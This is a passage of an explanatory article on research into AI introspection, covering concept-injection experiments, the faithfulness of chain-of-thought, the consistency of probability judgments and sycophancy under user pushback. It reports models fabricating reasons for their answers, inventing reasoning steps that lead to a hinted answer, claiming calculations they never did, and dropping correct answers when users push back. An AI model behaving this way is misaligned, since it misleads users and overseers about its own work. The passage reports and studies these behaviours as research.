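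*Sample binary causal claims*, a page on Adam Karvonen's website, shows 20 such claims. In one example, a user pasted in code for a film database and asked how to look up a film's reviews. The code named the reviews field "relatedReviews", but the model wrote "related_reviews" in 22 of 30 responses, which would make the program fail. The proposed cause was that the model converts a name to the usual Python style if it consists of ordinary words with an obvious version in that style. When the field was renamed "xyzFooBar", none of the 30 new responses contained the mistake.

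That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because once the field was renamed, the model had little reason to write "related_reviews", whatever had caused the original mistake. The rest of the investigation is more convincing. The model copied "xyzFooBar" correctly every time, and copied "relatedReviews" correctly when the field had a different type.

The model had given its own explanation in the response shown on the page, telling the user that "related_reviews" was the "related_name" they had defined. But the line of the user's code that it then quoted sets the related name to "reviews".

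A model's written reasoning can also be wrong about what caused its answer. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, about the rate expected by chance. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who favoured the right-most stockings, gave similar kinds of reasons.

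To test how well an observer could predict such effects, Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim about one edit. The false claims were plausible, since the investigating model had picked each of those edits as worth trying. On 1,294 claims about Google's Gemma 3 27B, Opus was correct about 73% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. That is a skill of about 0.44, and its discrimination was 0.81.

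The two Qwen models were initially worse than Opus at judging claims about their own behaviour. After training on tens of thousands of such claims, they roughly matched Opus. They did slightly better than Opus on a larger set that included vaguer causes, but Opus hadn't had this training. The smaller Qwen model did no better than an equally trained observer.

Karvonen and colleagues gave five observer models an explanation that the untrained Qwen model had written of its own behaviour, but reading it did not help any of them predict the effects of the edits either. Models' explanations did help in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but those models were explaining how they classified entries in a table, which may be easier than explaining a strange mistake in an open-ended reply.

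### Why causes are hard to report

A model might have better access to its activations than these results suggest and still be unable to say why it did something. One of the investigations involved a short function:

floor(random number between 0 and 1 × max) + min

With max set to 10 and min to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently led Gemma to treat the function as one that picks a number between a minimum and a maximum.

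Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus three kinds of tool that describe a model's activations in words. In this case, one tool described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which the researchers say helped. But across all the claims, none of the tools improved Opus's predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. For one tool, the researchers checked 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour and found the cause stated explicitly for only three.

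The tools may be poor, but the activations from a single run also may not show what caused the answer, because a cause is a fact about what would have happened under different conditions. If Gemma could read its own activations perfectly, it might find "min", "max" and the idea of a range, but it would still have to work out that it would have answered differently if the names had been "a" and "b".

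### Reasoning that the model needs

Reasoning that a model writes before answering is easier to defend as an account of how it reached the answer than an explanation it gives afterwards. Some tasks take more steps than a network can carry out while computing a single word. To multiply two long numbers, for example, a model may have to write down intermediate results and then use them. The written working is then part of how it reached the answer, so changing a digit in it should change the answer.

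Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting Claude models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task. Anthropic reports similar variation after examining Claude's activations. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, its activations included the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer.

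The hint experiments don't refute this defence. Models can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing out any reasoning, and a hint makes reasoning even less necessary. Reasoning can also be faithful without mentioning the hint, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider option C and find an argument for it. If the model then chooses C because of that argument, its stated reasoning is incomplete but not made up.

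A reader can't easily tell which parts of a model's written reasoning it needed to reach its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions research on models that settle on an answer early and keep writing out reasoning. Even correct reasoning may not determine the answer. With the short function, Gemma traced the arithmetic correctly step by step, then gave a range that contradicted it. As models improve, they may be able to do internally the reasoning that earlier models had to write out, and the written steps could then stop affecting the answer without looking any different.

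The defence also covers less than it seems to, because most written working is about the problem, not the model. The model has to get intermediate results right because a wrong one will usually spoil the answer. But if it gives a wrong reason for choosing *Phineas and Ferb*, the story will be just as good. The sentences in which a model explains why it is doing something are its observations about itself, and the task often doesn't need them.

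Necessary steps also depend on computation that the model doesn't write down. If 36 + 59 came up in the middle of a long multiplication, the model might have to write 95 to continue, and a reader could be confident that it had used that number. But the rough estimate and the memorised last digit still wouldn't appear in the working. If asked how it got 95, the model would probably say that it had carried the 1.

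## Can models notice what is happening inside them?

Tracing a model's computation, as researchers did when Haiku added 36 and 59, is slow. It is quicker to change a model's activations in a known way and ask the model what it notices. In concept injection, researchers add the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations while it is running. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares this to neurosurgery. The text the model reads stays the same, so someone who saw only that text couldn't tell whether a concept had been injected.

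Lindsey tested nine Claude models this way. His main experiment has five steps:

1. Find the concept's pattern. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", records its activations at one layer just before it replies, and subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread".
2. Explain the experiment. A prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials but not others.
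3. Inject the concept. From just before the question until the end of the reply, the researcher changes the activations at that layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept pattern

4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Repeat everything without step 3, and compare the answers.

### What Claude reported

When Lindsey injected the concept "constellations" into Claude Opus 4.1, it replied that it detected an injected thought and mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper. He then tried 50 randomly chosen words. To count as a success, a reply had to claim a detection, name the right concept, make the claim before using the word, and be coherent. Another Claude model graded the replies. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and both it and Opus 4 did better than the older models.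 In 100 runs without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect anything.

If we treat 20% as the rate at which Opus 4.1 says "yes" after an injection, its tracking score is 0.20. (The true rate may be higher, since some "yes" answers will have failed the other criteria.) If researchers inject a concept in half of all runs, nearly every "yes" is right, but only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56%, of the "no" answers are. When Opus 4.1 correctly says "no", it would probably have said the same after an injection, so its correct denials, unlike its correct detections, are mostly accidental.

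The result depended heavily on where the concept was injected and how strongly. Injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the network. If the injection was too weak, the model usually said that it detected nothing. If it was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. For example, a model injected with "dust" described a speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the model denied noticing an injection that had clearly affected its reply: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

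Injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to write about it, which is what researchers normally use the technique for. The model may then work out what was injected by reading its own text, which it can't have done if it reports the injection before the word appears. In one run at a later layer, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then used the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters, a conclusion anyone reading that sentence could have drawn.

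The order doesn't explain how the model gets the name right, though. Once it has said "yes", it has to name something, and the injection is already pushing it towards the right word, so the "yes" is the more informative part of the answer. A model might also say "yes" only because this gives it a chance to talk about the concept. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to tell the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which gave it that chance either way. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

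Even when a model really does detect an injection, it may invent the rest of its reply. Claude described some injections as intense, or as a light switched on in a dark room, and the experiment cannot confirm these details. The results also depend a good deal on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 replies after an injection were recognisably related to the injected concept.

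### Did the model mean to say that?

Lindsey also looked for a case where a model might use information about its own activations without being told to look for it. Developers can write part of Claude's reply, which it then continues. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind and filled in an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it normally called the word an accident. This is weak evidence that the model used its activations, because any reader can see that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence.

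Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence. Although the text was identical, Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often. Injecting an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, nor did injecting "bread" after the word had appeared. Opus 4.1's answer therefore depended partly on what its activations had contained before the word appeared, not only on whether "bread" fitted the sentence.

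When Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as the word it had intended, it also made up a reason for having thought of it. The claim about its intention may still have been grounded, because a model whose activations already contain "bread" might really have been about to say it.

This effect was strongest just over halfway through the network, and injecting at the layer that worked best in the main experiment had no effect. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms for different reports. If so, a model's success on one kind of question about its activations is weak evidence that it can answer others.

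### Detecting a change without identifying it

Outsiders can't inject anything into Claude, so other researchers have repeated the experiment on models they can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layer that gave the best result for each measure, Qwen detected 54% of injections but named the concept correctly in only 14%, and Llama detected 32% and named the concept correctly in 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 or 50 runs without one. These rates exclude garbled and off-topic replies.

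The wrong guesses had no apparent connection to the concepts the researchers had injected. A model that had partly recognised "justice", for example, might have guessed "law" or "court". Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words. Lindsey had noticed something similar in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained not to refuse requests. When it claimed to detect a thought that nobody had injected, "apple" was one of its two most common answers.

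Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On their account, when a model names the right concept, it is because the injection makes that word more likely, as it would in any other text.

They tested this by trying to change naming and detection separately. In one experiment, they replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept they were about to inject. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11.4 points. Without an injection, the added word never caused a false alarm. In another experiment, they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, and correct naming fell sharply. Correct names also appeared later in the replies than wrong ones, perhaps because the injection took time to steer the model away from "apple".

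On this account, the injection still helps the model give the correct name, because injecting "bread" makes it more likely to say "bread". But the model can do this without registering what its activations contain, as in the "love" report that Lindsey imagined. The "yes" is harder to explain this way, because there is no obvious reason why injecting "justice" would make the word "yes" more likely. Lederman and Mahowald compare their account to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice something real and then make up the details.

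### Signals that the answers deny

A model can carry information about an injection even when it answers that nothing happened. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a mid-sized open model. As a model reads, it stores some of its results for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. The researchers injected a concept only while Qwen processed the first exchange of a conversation, which they had written in advance, and stopped the injection before asking about it. Because the injection had not changed the text and was no longer active, any evidence of it had to come from the stored results.

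The probability of "yes", measured directly instead of by sampling thousands of replies, was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Someone chatting with this model would have concluded that it couldn't detect injections.

The activations showed something different. Normally, only the last layer's activations are converted into a prediction of the next word, but researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer to see which word it would predict. This technique is called the logit lens. After an injection, it showed a clear signal for "yes" from about layer 48 of 64, which peaked around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in the much larger Qwen and Llama models. When a model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in its middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an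 injection.

So when Qwen correctly says that nobody has injected anything, it is right by accident, because its answer doesn't use the relevant information in its activations. Post-training may have taught models to deny having inner states, which could explain why the signal fades, but the measurements don't show the cause.

Some prompts make Qwen much better at detecting injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a document that explained how a model can use stored results from earlier text and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The document raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% after an injection, but only from 0.2% to 0.8% without one. The tracking score therefore rose from 0.001 to 0.39. Texts of the same length about gardening and the history of introspection in psychology had little effect.

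Other results suggest that Qwen didn't need accurate information about how the injection works. The researchers compared prompts by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of injections the model detects and the share of clean runs in which it correctly says "no". Random guessing would score 50% on average.

| What the prompt says the researchers did | No document | Document on introspection |
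|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept into the activations (true) | 50% | 70% |
| Trained the model's weights towards a concept (false) | Not more than 61% | 84% |

With the same document, a false description of the change worked better than the true one. A third version of the question asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, without describing a mechanism. Balanced accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text, which no other combination exceeded. Qwen may have found this question easier because "a concept is salient" is closer to what its activations contain than "a researcher altered my activations".

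The effect of the document also varies between models. With it, balanced accuracy rose to 89% for Qwen2.5-72B but fell from 75% to 38% for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 50% means that Llama was more likely to say "yes" when nobody had injected anything than when someone had. No single prompt reliably brings out whatever information a model has.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether Qwen could tell which concept they had injected, by giving it a numbered list of nine. They measured the result as mutual information, the amount by which seeing the model's choice reduces uncertainty about the injected concept:

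mutual information = uncertainty before the choice − uncertainty after it

With nine equally likely concepts, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The document on introspection raised mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt reached 1.66 bits, which is like narrowing nine possibilities to about three. Under the best prompt, the model nearly always identified "programming" and usually "death" and "truth", but never "cats" or "bread".

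This is the best answer to the suspicion that injection only causes a general disturbance that makes the model say "yes", since such a disturbance wouldn't reveal which concept caused it. But the researchers took these choices from layer 62, and the information decreased in the final layers, so Qwen's actual answers would have been less accurate. Lederman and Mahowald also object that if "death" is still active in the stored results, it will stand out in a list of words whether or not the model recognises it as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply in part that prompts that helped Qwen detect injections also helped it identify them, with a correlation of 0.68, which suggests a shared ability. The two larger models showed no significant correlation.

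### How a disturbance becomes an answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the parts of a network that produce the "yes" in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They injected 500 concepts, mostly into Gemma 3 27B, and again found a moderate detection rate with no false alarms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes the two stages of the mechanism they found. Some features produce "no" as the default answer. Features earlier in the network respond to evidence of an injection and suppress the "no" features, which allows the model to say "yes".

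This arrangement would explain why models rarely raise false alarms but often miss an injection, since weak evidence leaves the default in place. It also means that the model doesn't say "yes" just because it suits the conversation, since the injection has to switch something off before the model can say it.

Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when a model was playing its trained assistant character, and concluded that post-training mostly brings out the ability. Lindsey's results also suggest this, because the Claude models he tested before post-training often reported injections when there were none, and were no more likely to report one when there was. These findings are some evidence against the argument that no stage of training encourages models to use information about themselves, although nobody has shown what in post-training is responsible for the ability.

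*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a model can locate an injected concept, rather than asking it a yes-or-no question. The prompt contains ten labelled words, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". The researchers look only at the first token of the answer, so the model can't use anything it has already written. The table shows averages over six kinds of label.

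| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing a position would be right 10% of the time. These rates overstate how well the models locate concepts in general, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in an earlier test. Without an injection, and with digits in random order as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

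The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier in the text. They found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3 to 4% of all heads, that affect whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer largely determine which position it reports.

They showed this by copying the heads' outputs between runs with the same text. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the position. They also combined gate outputs from an injection at one word with router outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38 to 40% of runs and the gate heads' word in only 3 to 5%.

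This is some of the clearest evidence against the accident claim for any kind of self-observation. The researchers can change the fact and see the answer change, and they can also block the path through which the fact affects the answer. The evidence is limited, though, because the fact is very simple and the models are small.

Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that models located well with concepts they located badly. The main change that reached the gate heads was 8 to 22% larger for the better concepts, but it was 20 to 80% stronger in the direction the heads respond to. A model's ability to report a change therefore seems to depend less on the change's size than on whether it takes a form the right heads respond to. Random patterns of the same size gave results below chance.

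### How much does finding the right place show?

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues asked how hard such a task is. They used OLMo 3, whose developers publish copies from different points in its training. The prompt had nine numbered sentences, and the researchers disturbed the activations on one of them with either a concept pattern or a random pattern. They compared the model's answer with that of a probe, a simple formula trained to find the disturbed sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

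Early in pretraining, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the 32-billion-parameter model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, before any post-training, the model's answers were right 90% of the time. The probe scored 37% even on an untrained network with random weights. In another test, with no question in the prompt, random networks still carried a trace of the disturbance 256 tokens later.

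A disturbance spreads through the network because later tokens draw on earlier ones, and it leaves a trace that a probe can easily read. Rubin and colleagues argue that a model can locate the disturbance without any general ability to inspect its own computation. They don't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe, but if it does, the task is much easier than explaining its reasoning. Haiku might therefore pass this test and still say, falsely, that it added two numbers by carrying the 1.

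That limits what success means, but the answers weren't accidental, because after full training OLMo's answers changed with the location of the disturbance. The early version's activations contained the location but its answers didn't depend on it, which is more like what Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in Qwen. Small changes in the experiment also had large effects, so a model that fails at one setting may succeed at another. The fully trained base model was right 90% of the time when the researchers injected the disturbance at the first layer, but only 38% of the time when they injected it at layer 6 at the same relative strength.

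Rubin and colleagues describe related work by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026). Dropout switches off some activations at random, and Gaussian noise adds random numbers to them. Neither contains a concept, so a correct report can't come from a push towards a particular word. Fornasiere and colleagues tested OLMo at several stages of training and found that the ability to locate these disturbances emerged during pretraining. This suggests that it develops differently from the yes-or-no detection in Macar and colleagues' study, which depended more on post-training.

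In other experiments, models were much less sensitive to random noise than to concepts. Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 of 100 random patterns, although Lindsey had made them as large as a concept injected at four times the usual strength. Random noise had almost no effect on the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested. A model that only checked whether its activations were unusually large would have reacted to noise and concepts alike, so such a check can't fully explain how these two models detected concepts.

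### Other reasons to say "yes"

An injection could make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that injections did make a model more likely to say "yes" in general, as Rubin and colleagues report. According to Zou and colleagues, this bias did not explain all of the model's ability to pick out the disturbed sentence from a list of ten, which is one reason later studies test whether models can locate a disturbance.

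Lindsey's control may miss a general push because of how scores turn into probabilities. Suppose an injection adds a fixed amount to the following quantity, whatever the question is:

advantage of "yes" = log(P(yes) / P(no))

If P(yes) starts at 0.8%, adding 4.4 to its log-odds raises it to about 40%. If it starts at 0.001%, as it might for "Can humans breathe underwater?", the same addition raises it to less than 0.1%. A tester who counted answers would see a large effect on the question about injections and none on the control, even though the log-odds rose by the same amount for both.

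In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested whether injecting a thought into Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to say "yes" to questions about the injection than to unrelated control questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The push towards "yes" on the control questions was large enough to explain the whole increase on the question about injections. A correct "yes" from this model would therefore depend on the injection but still be accidental, because the model would have been just as inclined to say "yes" to an unrelated question.

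This explanation doesn't work for every model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included questions with no settled answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Qwen says "yes" to these about half the time. A push of 4.4 would raise that to almost 99%, but the largest change was 8 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald measured the ratio of "yes" to "no" inside their models and found that an injection made "yes" less likely on ordinary questions.

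However, Lederman and Mahowald's models also agreed with some strange claims when the question resembled the one about injections. At one setting, Qwen3-235B said in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, an injection also made it as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At some layers, it reported its own injections clearly more often than it made any of these false claims, and Lederman and Mahowald base their case on those layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results have a similar problem. Injection shifted Qwen's answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 points, compared with 39 for the question about injections, and under some prompts it shifted them more.

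A reasonable reading is that injection makes models less sure of a "no" they held weakly, and that some models also respond more specifically to being asked about injections. Only the more specific response is a self-observation, but the headline detection rates include both effects.

### When the prompt does the pushing

Singh and colleagues accept that a model needs privileged access to detect an injection, since the text contains no sign of it. But they object that the model's answers in Lindsey's experiment can't show whether it detects that someone altered its activations or only that something is unusual, because both are true in exactly the same runs.

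They separated the two by adding what they call a gaslight condition. The researchers leave the activations alone, but the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it. This should make the model's activations unusual through ordinary reading. They tested five open models in two ways:

- In the two-way test, the model can report an injected thought or no disturbance, as in Lindsey's study.
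- In the three-way test, it can also say that the text of the prompt is pushing it towards a concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result in the two-way test, with few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections. But they often reported an injected thought when only the prompt was influencing them. In the three-way test, Llama did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result but also failed the three-way test. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything. No model passed the three-way test with any wording that had reproduced Lindsey's result.

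Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They also question Lindsey's measure of introspection because Llama 3.1 70B would score substantially higher on it than the Claude models he tested. Even a model that passed the three-way test wouldn't meet their second-order condition, because it could tell the two kinds of run apart by some simple signature.

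The two-way result has a milder interpretation. If a model is told to be obsessed with bread and can only answer "injected thought" or "nothing", neither answer lets it report that instruction. If it picks the first, it may be correctly reporting that something is pushing it towards bread, without identifying the source. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its own states without identifying where they came from.

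The three-way result is harder to excuse. The sentence about the obsession is in the prompt, so an observer model with only the text could identify every gaslight run. Models that fail to do this are failing at more than self-observation. The task may have confused them, or the description of the experiment may have made them more likely to answer "injection". The test would be more informative with a subtler prompt, or with models that can at least recognise the obvious one.

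Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between introspection and anomaly detection. They think a model that detects a change inside itself is introspecting if its report meets Lindsey's criteria. The counterfactual test is more useful here. If Llama says "I detect an injected thought" after an injection, it would usually have said something else if nothing had been steering it, so its report that something is going on is grounded. But it might well have said the same thing if the prompt had been steering it instead, so the part of the report that attributes the change to an injection may be right only by accident.

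### What outsiders can't test

Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), written for the research organisation Eleos AI, is the broadest attempt so far to sort out these results. Shiller reproduced the existing experiments on a wide range of models, studied how far models' answers depend on a trained identity that denies having mental states, and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He describes the overall picture as "fairly messy". He thinks other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection and generally undermine the case for it, but he doesn't think the question is settled.

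Shiller's conclusion depends partly on his assumption that we shouldn't expect current training methods to produce introspection. On that assumption, a simpler explanation that covers most of the evidence from open models should make us doubt the rest. Someone who thinks that post-training gives models a use for information about their own states would find this argument less convincing, because a weak and unreliable ability would also produce messy results. Lindsey himself calls the ability highly unreliable and says that failure remains the norm.

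Both sides can agree that no single explanation will cover every model. A general push towards "yes" explains Llama 3.1 8B's answers but not those of the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested. A response to anything unusual might explain why that Qwen model says "yes", but not how well its activations distinguish "programming" from "death". The lingering effect of the injected concept might explain that distinction, but it doesn't explain how the models Zou and colleagues tested find the right position among ten.

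The models most likely to have a real ability are also the hardest to check. Shiller points out that researchers outside the leading companies can't test them directly, because injecting a concept requires access to the activations. He argues that researchers with such access now have to show that their models are different. Anthropic could do much of this with existing experiments. It could measure how much the model favors "yes" on unrelated questions instead of counting answers, run the three-way test on Claude, and check whether Claude's wrong guesses are related to the injected concept or are mostly "apple".

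## Do a model's statements agree with one another?

Someone without an answer key or access to a model's activations can still ask the model several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance of no rain tomorrow. These add up to 115% instead of 100%, so at least one must be off by 7.5 percentage points or more, whatever the true chance of rain.

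When two of a model's statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Agreement shows much less, because a model that has memorised the sentence "I always tell the truth" will repeat it in every conversation, whether or not it is true.

### Probabilities that don't add up

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by imagining a gambler who bets at the model's odds. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. In the rain example, the gambler could sell the model a £1 bet on rain for 70p and a £1 bet on a dry day for 45p. The gambler collects £1.15 and pays out £1 whether or not it rains, making a profit of 15p on £2 of bets, or 0.075 per pound. The profit per pound is zero only if the probabilities are coherent, and it equals the smallest change that would make them coherent,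 here 7.5 percentage points.

One study asked 15 models about the next day's return for 100 combinations of stock and date, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% for the two ranges together, when the sum is 78.33%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least. Making a set of forecasts coherent would have meant moving at least one of them by an average of about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent but inaccurate.

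Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS less coherent, and a user's uninformed guess of 70% reduced its coherence more. Little of this was due to chance, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt. The model could then make its numbers add up as it wrote them, so a fair test has to ask the questions separately.

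Newer models usually pass the simplest check. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them, and for every one, probabilities that should have added up to 100% typically did so to within about 2 points. He also gave them a harder problem. In one example, a newspaper reports on whether a factory will close, and the model has to judge from the paper's record whether it is careful or careless. Its answers should satisfy

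P(closes) = P(careful) × P(closes if careful) + P(careless) × P(closes if careless)

The correct value is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Each model gave the five probabilities in separate conversations. On problems like this, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than 2 points on average from the answers implied by their other probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

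These gaps help identify inaccurate answers. Within each model, answers with a large gap were on average two to five times as far from the truth as answers with a small one. Some of this difference is inevitable, because two different answers to one question can't both be right. But the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. The direct answer was usually the less accurate of the two for Gemini and the more accurate for Haiku.

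A stated probability is also an observation about how sure the model is. If the probability depends on how someone divides up the question, the model may have no settled degree of confidence to observe.

### The same question in other words

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning and put them to 13 mostly older models. They switched off random sampling, so any change in an answer came from the wording. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when they took its most common result across all the wordings. But for 16% of the questions, the original result differed from the most common one, and for 31% the results varied with the wording. If such a model says "I know the answer to that", the claim may be true for only some wordings of the question.

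More recent models seem more consistent, at least on moral questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs, although ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

Changing the language can affect answers more. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on political proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time, but a Mistral model did so only 50.0% of the time. The Mistral model voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh. The Romansh figure is based on only about 28 answers, because the model refused many of the questions.

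Some of this may come from wording rather than language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded a political questionnaire within each language. The answers to the two versions were highly correlated, but the rewording moved four models' economic scores in English by 0.9 to 2.5 points. A model's statement "I'm politically centrist" may therefore accurately describe its answers to one version of a questionnaire but not another.

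### Under pushback

In all 21 of its first answers, Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it. When a user said they were fairly confident that this was wrong, Sonnet changed its verdict.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 models in about 760,000 replayed conversations. In each, they showed a model its earlier answer, added one line from the user and asked again. They then repeated the conversation without that line, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. The table shows how many percentage points two kinds of line added to the share of changed verdicts on 240 moral questions.

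| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How easily a model gave way to a user's opinion barely predicted how easily it gave way to a challenge. If Sonnet 4.6 said "I don't change my mind just because a user disagrees", the claim would be nearly true when users state an opinion but clearly false when they express mild doubt.

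A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake, and on arithmetic problems Huang and Zhang could check which answer was right. Under most kinds of pushback, Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation in its reply, and between 85% and 94% of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without showing any calculation, and when a user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. Both models contradicted themselves, but Sonnet's second answer was usually better than its first. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) reports that small models were three to five times as likely to abandon a correct answer as to fix a wrong one, but that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did not show this difference.

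In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) challenged models' correct answers with an argument instead of a disagreeing user. They told each of seven models to argue for a wrong answer to an exam question. In a new conversation, they asked the same model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it the argument it had written. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%.

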